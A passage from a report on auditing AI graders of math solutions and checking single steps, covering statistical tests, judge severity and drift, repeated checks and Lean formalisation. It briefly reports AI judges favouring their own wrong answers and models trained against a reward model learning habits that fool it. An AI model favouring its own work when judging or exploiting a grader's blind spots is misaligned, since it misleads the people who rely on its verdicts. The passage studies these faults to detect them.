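The net rise is 40 passes out of 400, or 10 percentage points. If polish had no effect, the 80 changed verdicts should split about evenly between the two directions. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

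(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 1,600 / 80 = 20

Chance would produce a value above 3.84 in only 5% of audits, and a value of 20 or more in about one in 100,000. The 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from about 5.7 to 14.3 points. Treating the plain and polished versions as two unrelated groups would give a statistic of only 8.1, because it ignores that both versions contain the same step. When few verdicts change, an exact version of the test is better, and Taşaltı and colleagues used one.

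Imperfect style edits could account for part of the rise. Shihab and colleagues found that 3.6% of restatements were invalid edits. If polishing had accidentally repaired steps at the same rate, it would have repaired about 14. Even if all 14 were among the 60 new passes, excluding them would leave a split of 46 to 20 and a statistic of 10.2.

Some AI graders also change their verdicts from one run to the next. Grading the plain versions twice shows how many changes to expect without any edit. If about 20 verdicts change in each direction between these runs, the 20 passes that became fails after the edit are probably noise. If the 400 steps come from only 40 problems, the auditor should calculate the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole problems instead of single steps, because steps from one problem tend to succeed or fail together.

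For a grader that gives scores, an audit should report both the average change in score and the change in the correlation between scores and correctness, because the average can hide damage. When Shihab and colleagues added restatements, the correlation for Math-Shepherd fell from 0.381 to about 0.253. The padding had raised some scores and lowered others for reasons unrelated to correctness. The average score fell by 0.027, which alone would suggest that the padding had not affected its grading.

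### Rates by error type and position

An overall rate can hide a type of error that the grader nearly always misses. The table shows o4-mini's false-positive rates in Mittal and Arike's single-step test, calculated from the accuracies they report.

| Change to the step | Wrong steps | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Number changed | 130 | 6.9% |
| Operator changed | 117 | 5.1% |
| Minor rewrite | 161 | 8.7% |
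| Moderate rewrite | 37 | 18.9% |
| Major rewrite | 5 | 0% |

Moderate rewrites look hardest to catch, but that result rests on only seven missed errors. On average, the wrong steps that o4-mini passed came slightly earlier in the solution and contained fewer mathematical symbols than the ones it caught. The symbols may have helped by giving o4-mini something definite to check, though steps with more symbols probably differ in other ways too.

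The test needs a separate category for missing steps. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which tests reasoning about images, both people and models found omissions harder to detect than contradictions or invented facts. Mittal and Arike removed 70% of the middle steps from mathematical solutions, and the judges still rated the solutions' completeness at about 3 out of 4 on average.

The audit must be large enough to support breakdowns by error type and position. If 400 wrong steps cover five error types and three positions, each combination has about 27 steps, and a measured rate of 50% could be off by 19 points either way. Reporting results by type and by position separately is more realistic, because each type then has 80 steps and the margin falls to about 11 points.

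### Estimating style effects without editing

Sometimes an auditor has only ordinary solutions, with scores from the grader and from experts. Regression can then estimate whether the grader favours a style among solutions that the experts scored equally:

grader's score = a + b × expert's score + c × symbol density + d × length + problem effect + writer effect + error

Here c is the expected change in the grader's score when symbol density rises by one unit and the other terms in the formula stay fixed. The problem and writer effects matter because some fields need more notation and some models write longer proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues found a weak correlation between LaTeX density and two judges' scores on QEDBench, and a regression like this would measure how much of that correlation remains among equally good proofs.

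Errors in the experts' scores can make a grader appear to reward style when it doesn't. For example, if a grader measures the true quality of each solution perfectly, true quality accounts for 80% of the variation in the experts' scores, and quality and symbol density have a correlation of 0.3, the regression will still show the grader's score rising by about 0.06 standard deviations for each standard deviation of density. This happens because density carries some information about quality that the noisy expert score lacks. Averaging the scores of several independent experts reduces the problem.

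If the experts reward polish themselves, holding their scores fixed can lead to the opposite mistake, because it hides any bias that the grader shares with them. A planted error avoids this problem because the correct verdict does not depend on anyone's taste.

### Severity, halo and drift

Educational researchers have long separated different kinds of error in human marking. Severity is a marker's tendency to give low scores in general, and drift is a change in a marker's standards over time. A common tool for measuring severity is the many-facet Rasch model, which in one form is

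log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

where Pₖ is the probability of mark k, θ is the quality of the work, α is the marker's severity, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, ρ is the effect of a particular run and τₖ is the difficulty of reaching mark k from the one below. Comparing α across dates reveals drift. A halo effect appears in what the model leaves unexplained, as scores on separate criteria that are all unexpectedly high for the same piece of work.

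*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied these methods to 12 AI judges and 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. On the Portuguese essays, marked out of 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 below. Yet all 12 judges' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because taking 100 points off every essay leaves their order unchanged.

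New versions of the judges shifted the average score by between 19 and 133 points. Regrading the same 20 essays reliably detected four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays. Anyone who relies on a commercial AI grader could keep a fixed set of planted errors and regrade it to detect similar shifts.

The findings on halo are less certain. The AI judges at first seemed to show at least as much halo as trained people, but that comparison used different essays and criteria for the two groups. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same essays, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human markers. Scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the effect among the cheaper judges.

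Sunkavalli also had to deal with noisy human scores. The AI judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. But some essays were in the weakest group because a marker had been unusually harsh, so any independent second score would tend to be higher. To remove this effect, Sunkavalli grouped English essays by one person's scores and compared the AI judges with a second person. The judges still favoured weak essays in two of the four sets.

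These figures concern essays, but the model can be adapted for proofs by adding a term for polish that differs between graders. This term shows whether one grader gives more credit for polish than another does. Severity alone does not measure the fault, because a lenient grader passes more wrong steps whether or not they are polished.

### Self-preference or a liking for polish?

An AI judge may favour its own solutions because they are better, because it likes their style, or because it misses its own mistakes. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used problems with known answers to separate justified preferences from harmful ones. On MATH-500, in pairs with exactly one right answer, Qwen2.5-72B was correct more than 95% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. Having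 the judge write out long reasoning before its verdict reduced such errors, which suggests that it was partly repeating its original mistake, not just responding to a familiar style.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares answers that two other models scored as nearly equal in quality. It measures how often a judge picks its own answer, then subtracts a baseline taken from comparisons that exclude the judge's answers. This removes preferences that the judge would show towards any model's writing.

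To test whether a judge favors its own wrong solutions, an auditor can compare it with a judge that wrote none of the solutions. Suppose judge A passes 50% of its own wrong solutions and 30% of model B's, a gap of 20 points. Judge C, which wrote neither set, passes 45% of A's and 35% of B's, a gap of 10 points. Half of A's apparent self-preference then comes from something that C also responds to, such as more polish or subtler errors in A's solutions.

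These explanations can be separated by having another model rewrite both sets in one style. If C's 10-point gap disappears, polish was the likely cause, and if it remains, A's errors are probably harder to find. If A still shows extra leniency towards its own rewritten solutions, the cause is probably errors it cannot recognise, since the rewriting has removed most traces of its style.

### What the audit misses

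Planted errors include only the kinds someone thought of, and natural errors enter the audit only if an expert finds them. If two experts search independently, comparing their lists gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, so they have found 46 different errors. The second expert found 24 of the first expert's 40, or 60%. If the second expert also found 60% of all the errors, there are about 50 in total (30 / 0.6), and about four remain unfound. The true number is probably higher, because each expert is more likely to miss a fluent error that the other missed.

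A model trained against a PRM can learn habits that the audited solutions seldom contain, as the rewording test after training showed. Tiwari and colleagues therefore recommend including such training in tests of a PRM. At several points during training, experts can mark the solutions that the PRM scored highest and add any new kinds of error to the audit. A test that takes less compute is to draw many solutions from a model that hasn't been trained against the PRM and check the highest-scoring ones, but this can only reveal errors that the model already makes occasionally.

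## How can a fluent error be caught in a single solution?

Unlike an auditor, someone checking a single solution has no known errors to count, and often has no reference solution. They have to test each step's claim and ignore how well it reads. Some tests take seconds by hand, while the most laborious requires translating the step into a language that a computer can check.

### Substituting values

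The quickest test is to substitute the claimed solutions into the equation. The student says that 3 and −2 both solve √(x+6) = x. Substituting −2 exposes the error in either wording, but 3 satisfies the equation, so the checker has to try both values.

An invalid method can also pass a test by luck. Cancelling the shared digit gives the right answer for 16/64 and 26/65, but it turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. The best values to try are those a stricter condition would exclude, such as zero, negative numbers and the smallest case.

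*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tests language models on research conjectures, gives its AI reviewers a procedure for checking counterexamples in harder cases. The reviewer checks that the counterexample meets every hypothesis, writes out the exact negation of the claim, and recalculates the deciding quantities from the original definitions. The student claimed that √(x+6) = x and x + 6 = x² are equivalent when x ≥ −6. The negation is that, for some x ≥ −6, one equation holds and the other fails. The value −2 meets the condition, and it satisfies the second equation because both sides equal 4. It fails the first because √(−2+6) is 2, not −2, so the counterexample is genuine.

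A counterexample refutes one claim but doesn't test the rest of the solution. A mathematician posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) described receiving a counterexample to a lemma in a published paper. The lemma was false, although the main theorem did not need it. But the sender had missed an incorrect description of a key definition earlier in the paper, and the referee had apparently missed it too.

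Failing to find a counterexample is weaker evidence than finding one. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents in economic theory, warns that a numerical check can confirm a claim only for the one set of random numbers it used.

### Naming the rule and its conditions

Every inference relies on a rule, which writers often leave out. The checker can write down the rule with its conditions, then look for each condition in the solution. The student needs the rule that if a and b are both non-negative, then a = b exactly when a² = b². Here b is x, so the rule requires x ≥ 0, but the solution states only x ≥ −6.

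This check takes longer than substitution because the checker must know the rule or look it up. But it works even when there is nothing convenient to substitute, as with the misuse of Jensen's inequality that an adversarially trained PRM failed to detect.

There is little direct evidence on how many errors this habit catches. In the closest study, *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), language models found more errors when they examined a proof a few lines at a time than when they checked the whole proof once. This supports close reading in general, but the experiment did not test whether naming the rules helps.

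### Working out the step before reading it

A reader who has seen a fluent step may find it hard to think of any other, so the checker can cover the step and work it out before reading it. Suppose a solution has reached the roots 3 and −2, and the next step is to decide which of them solve the original equation. The checker finds that only 3 does, then uncovers the step and reads "3 and −2 both work". The checker's answer and the solution's answer conflict, so one of them must be wrong.

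*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) used this method on work done with an AI system. Where possible, the system calculated a quantity twice, using independent methods. For example, it derived a result about the game Chomp in two different mathematical settings, then confirmed it with a separately written program. The project also tested new methods on problems with known answers first, which exposed a sign error and a faulty library routine.

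Two derivations can share a mistake, especially if the same person or model does both. A model may stand by its own wrong answer, as Qwen2.5-72B usually did on MATH-500. *Theorist Toolbox* describes the same danger with two models, where a flawed lemma will pass if the model that writes the proof and the model that checks it both treat it as true.

Comparing only the results also misses bad reasoning that reaches a true statement, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, so the checker has to compare the methods as well.

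### Stripping out the prose

For a longer solution, the checker can rewrite every step as a bare claim, with the earlier claims it depends on. Both versions of the student's step then become:

1. x ≥ −6, so that the root exists.
2. From 1: √(x+6) = x ⇔ x + 6 = x².
3. From 2: the solutions are −2 and 3.

Without the words "equivalence" and "solution set", line 2 is supported only by line 1, which doesn't specify the sign of x. The list shows where to apply the other tests, though it doesn't show that line 2 is false. As with any rewriting, the checker must take care not to correct the mistake by accident.

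*VeryTrace* (2026) automates a similar process by rewriting each step in a small formal language, then checking the structure and constraints. On the school arithmetic problems in ProcessBench, it found 90.3% of the errors, and 89.5% of the errors it reported were real. Those problems translate easily into bare claims. More complicated reasoning may be reduced to one coarse step, which hides the detail the rewriting was meant to expose. The number of checks also grows with the number of steps.

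### Repeating the check

A checker that misses an error may catch it on another attempt. A strict rule is to run several independent checks and reject the solution if any of them finds an error. If each check catches an error half the time, four checks all miss it 0.5⁴ of the time, or about 6%. But if each check wrongly rejects a sound solution 5% of the time, four checks together reject 1 − 0.95⁴ of them, or about 19%.

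The 6% assumes that the checks fail independently. Now suppose that one error in five is invisible to every check, and that each check catches 62.5% of the rest. A single check still catches half of all errors, but repeating it helps much less:

| Checks | Errors missed, independent checks | Errors missed, shared blind spot | Sound solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 10% |
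| 4 | 6% | 22% | 19% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 20% | 34% |

When the checks share this blind spot, going from four checks to eight catches almost no more errors but rejects many more sound solutions. If half of all solutions are wrong, one that has passed four checks has a 21% chance of being wrong, compared with 7% if the checks were independent.

Huang and colleagues tested the strict rule on 1,000 human-graded olympiad solutions, counting a solution as correct only if it had full marks. Their best method first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. The table gives the results for GPT-5-mini. The false-positive rate for the single check is calculated from the other scores they report.

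| Method | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| One check of the whole proof | about 34% | 8.3% |
| Up to seven checks, any can reject | 18.4% | 15.0% |

The false-positive rate fell by almost half, but it would have fallen much further if the checks were independent. GPT-5-mini has up to three chances to catch an error in a long proof, when it checks the whole proof, one half and one quarter. If each check independently missed 34% of the flawed proofs, two checks would miss about 12% and three about 4%. GPT-5-mini apparently misses some errors no matter how many times it checks.

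Taking a majority vote among repeated checks barely changed the results. If most checks miss an error, the vote will too. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many AI agents for research mathematics in which the final review rejects a proof if it finds one concrete fatal defect, however many reviewers approved it. Requiring a concrete defect should limit false rejections, because someone can examine the objection.

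Some of the rejections counted as false were correct. Huang and colleagues looked at 20 cases in which GPT-5-mini had rejected a proof that human graders gave full marks. It had found a critical error the humans missed in 10 cases and a minor one in 6, and its objection was baseless in the other 4. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. Strict repetition therefore suits a strong grader much better than a weak one, for which it mostly adds false alarms.

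The strict checks also guided revisions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad without checking, 17 with twelve repeated checks of the whole proof, and 22 with the method that divides the proof. Dividing the proof also used about a quarter less computation than the twelve checks. These are single runs on six problems, and on one problem the score fell from 6 to 4.

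Different kinds of check should be less likely to miss the same error than one check repeated. For example, substituting −2 would expose the student's error even to someone who had reviewed the rule about squaring four times and wrongly accepted it each time.

### Checking a step in Lean

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean is the one that most of the recent AI work uses. People and language models can write a Lean proof however they like, because a small program called the kernel checks the result. According to lecture notes from MIT, users have to trust only the kernel.

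Checking a step takes three stages. A person or a language model first writes the step as a formal statement, with the earlier results as assumptions. Lean then checks that the statement makes sense as code, and a prover, usually another language model, tries to find a proof that the kernel accepts. For the student's step, the statement would be:

for every real number x ≥ −6, √(x+6) = x ⇔ x + 6 = x²

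A prover will always fail on a false statement, but failure alone doesn't show that the statement is false. *ProofGap* (2026) lists three possible causes for a failed formal check: the original argument is wrong, the translation is wrong, or the prover is too weak.

Proving the negation removes much of this doubt. Here the prover can use x = −2 to prove that the equivalence fails. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs* (2025) applies this to software. If the system can't prove a statement, it tries to prove the negation, and leaves the case to a person if that fails too. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) trains models to propose counterexamples and to prove in Lean that they work. Training models to write the proofs helped more than training them to propose counterexamples.

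Looking for disproofs does not always find more errors. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025), which concerns a language for specifying computer systems, tried to disprove every intermediate claim that a model proposed. This found no false claims that the existing checks had missed, perhaps because the model rarely proposed false ones.

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is a grader that checks ordinary solutions in Lean one step at a time. Each step gets one of four outcomes: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved. One example in the paper, which has the same form as the student's claim, is that |x+4||x−1| + |x+4||x+5| = 0 if and only if x + 4 = 0. The prover proved both directions.

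The grader translated 30,809 of 43,652 steps (about 71%) into valid Lean statements and proved 81.2% of those. A failed proof was only weak evidence of an error. Of the steps the grader proved, 56.7% belonged to solutions with right answers, compared with 40.4% of those it translated but could not prove.

Combining these outcomes with a PRM worked better than using either alone. On MATH-500, Llama 3.1 gave the right answer 49.1% of the time. Choosing the best of five solutions raised this to 55.1% with the Lean outcomes, 58.1% with the Math-Shepherd PRM, and 60.0% with both. Liu and colleagues estimate that checking a step this way takes four to eight times as many model queries as scoring it with a PRM.

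### How often translation fails

Lean can accept a statement as valid code even if it means something different from the original step. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured this on 227 university-level statements. One AI agent produced valid code for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges agreed that the meaning was right for only 57.7%. People reviewed the rejected translations and confirmed that most of this gap came from real errors, so about 27% of the valid code was mistranslated. Stronger models did much better. For two of them, only 4 of 54 rejected translations contained a real error, and the judges had wrongly rejected the other 50.

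*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. One of its examples is the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. In Lean, the empty set is compact, so a translation that leaves out "non-empty" is false, and a grader that relied on it would reject a sound step.

Lean's standard library similarly defines the square root of a negative number as 0, so the true claim that √(x+6) = 0 only at x = −6 becomes false in Lean unless the statement adds x ≥ −6.

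A sound step can also fail a check in Lean for trivial reasons. *LeanPRM* (2026), which uses Lean to label steps for training a grader, describes a step that correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ. The Lean version named the library's theorem in a form that Lean did not accept, so the step got the label "theorem misapplication".

These failures mostly make a formal grader too harsh. *LeanSide* (2026) checks proofs written in ordinary language by translating them into Lean. Among 137 proofs that experts reviewed, the system passed very few wrong or incomplete ones, but it marked 11 of the 56 fully correct ones as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, a false-negative rate of 27%. Most PRMs have the opposite fault, so this system's rejections need more review than its passes.

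### Proving the wrong statement

False positives remain possible because the kernel checks only the statement it receives. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the kernel does not certify that the formal statement matches the intended problem or that the problem is correct. In the first run of *Beyond Correctness* (2026), all five translations of research results were empty files, which Lean accepted because they contained no mistakes.

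Less obvious mismatches look like real mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, gives a short piece of code that seems to state Fermat's Last Theorem. But the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The post also examines the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which came with Lean code. In around 38 of 290 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

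Comparator, a tool listed on Lean's package index, Reservoir, checks that a submitted proof proves the exact statement a person supplies, using only permitted axioms. It can also check the proof with a second kernel. Someone still has to read the statement and decide whether it means what the solution claims.

A valid formal proof of a correct statement may still leave the written argument unchecked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean version and shows that the two do not correspond. The Lean proof establishes its own theorem, but it does not verify steps in the written proof that it does not contain.

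They also prove that no algorithm can translate every ambiguous mathematical text faithfully. A particular step can still be translated reliably, especially if it is short and a person can read the translation.

A step-level grader has to check the reasoning in a step as well as its result. Lean can easily prove that 16/64 = 1/4, but that does not show that cancelling the sixes is valid. The grader has to translate the cancellation rule instead: for any non-zero digits a, b and c, (10a + b)/(10b + c) = a/c. Lean can disprove that with the counterexample 12/24. *FaithSieve* (2026) makes the same point about chains of reasoning. If a solution derives Q from P and then R from Q, proving that P implies R does not show that either step was sound.

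### Errors found by formalisation

By late 2026, AI systems could translate very large bodies of mathematics. In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, wrote about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days.

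The translation exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typing mistakes, errors in tables and missing hypotheses, but Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a key claim in John Walter's 1986 argument fails for the group PSL₂(49). The error had remained for forty years in a proof that specialists relied on.

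Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem itself is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. As with Kempe's mistake about map colouring, the error in the argument was harder to detect because the conclusion was true, so nobody could find a counterexample to it.

A reader who wants to confirm what Axiom proved has to trust or check about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of Xena's November post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. The proof is strong evidence that these definitions are right, because a definition that described the wrong group would usually leave a real one off the list and make the theorem false. However, the proof would not reveal a definition that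 was too broad.

Few people marking a single solution have the resources for an effort on this scale. Just compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For smaller problems, *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that recent systems can cost over $50 per formal proof. It therefore makes sense to reserve Lean for steps that are still in doubt after the cheaper tests.

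### Reasoning that resists formalisation

Lean handles algebra and number theory better than geometry and combinatorics. In *Safe*, the prover succeeded on 82.1% of the translated number theory steps and 72.3% of the geometry steps, and some steps were never translated into formal statements.

Other errors occur before the formal proof begins. In one problem from *Safe*, a shirt costs $14.40 after 60% off. The Lean version assumes that 14.40 is 0.4 times the original price and proves that the price was $36. If a student had misread the discount and assumed 0.6 instead, Lean would have accepted a proof that the price was $24, because it takes the assumption as given.

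The same problem affects most reasoning outside mathematics. A legal or medical argument may follow logically from premises that are false, out of date or irrelevant to the case. A checker can still reduce it to bare claims, name the rule behind each inference and look for a case where the rule fails. But someone must also check the premises against evidence, and competent people may disagree about what the evidence supports. A grader should be able to mark such steps "inconclusive", as the reviewers in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* can, so that an unverified step doesn't pass just because nobody has refuted it.
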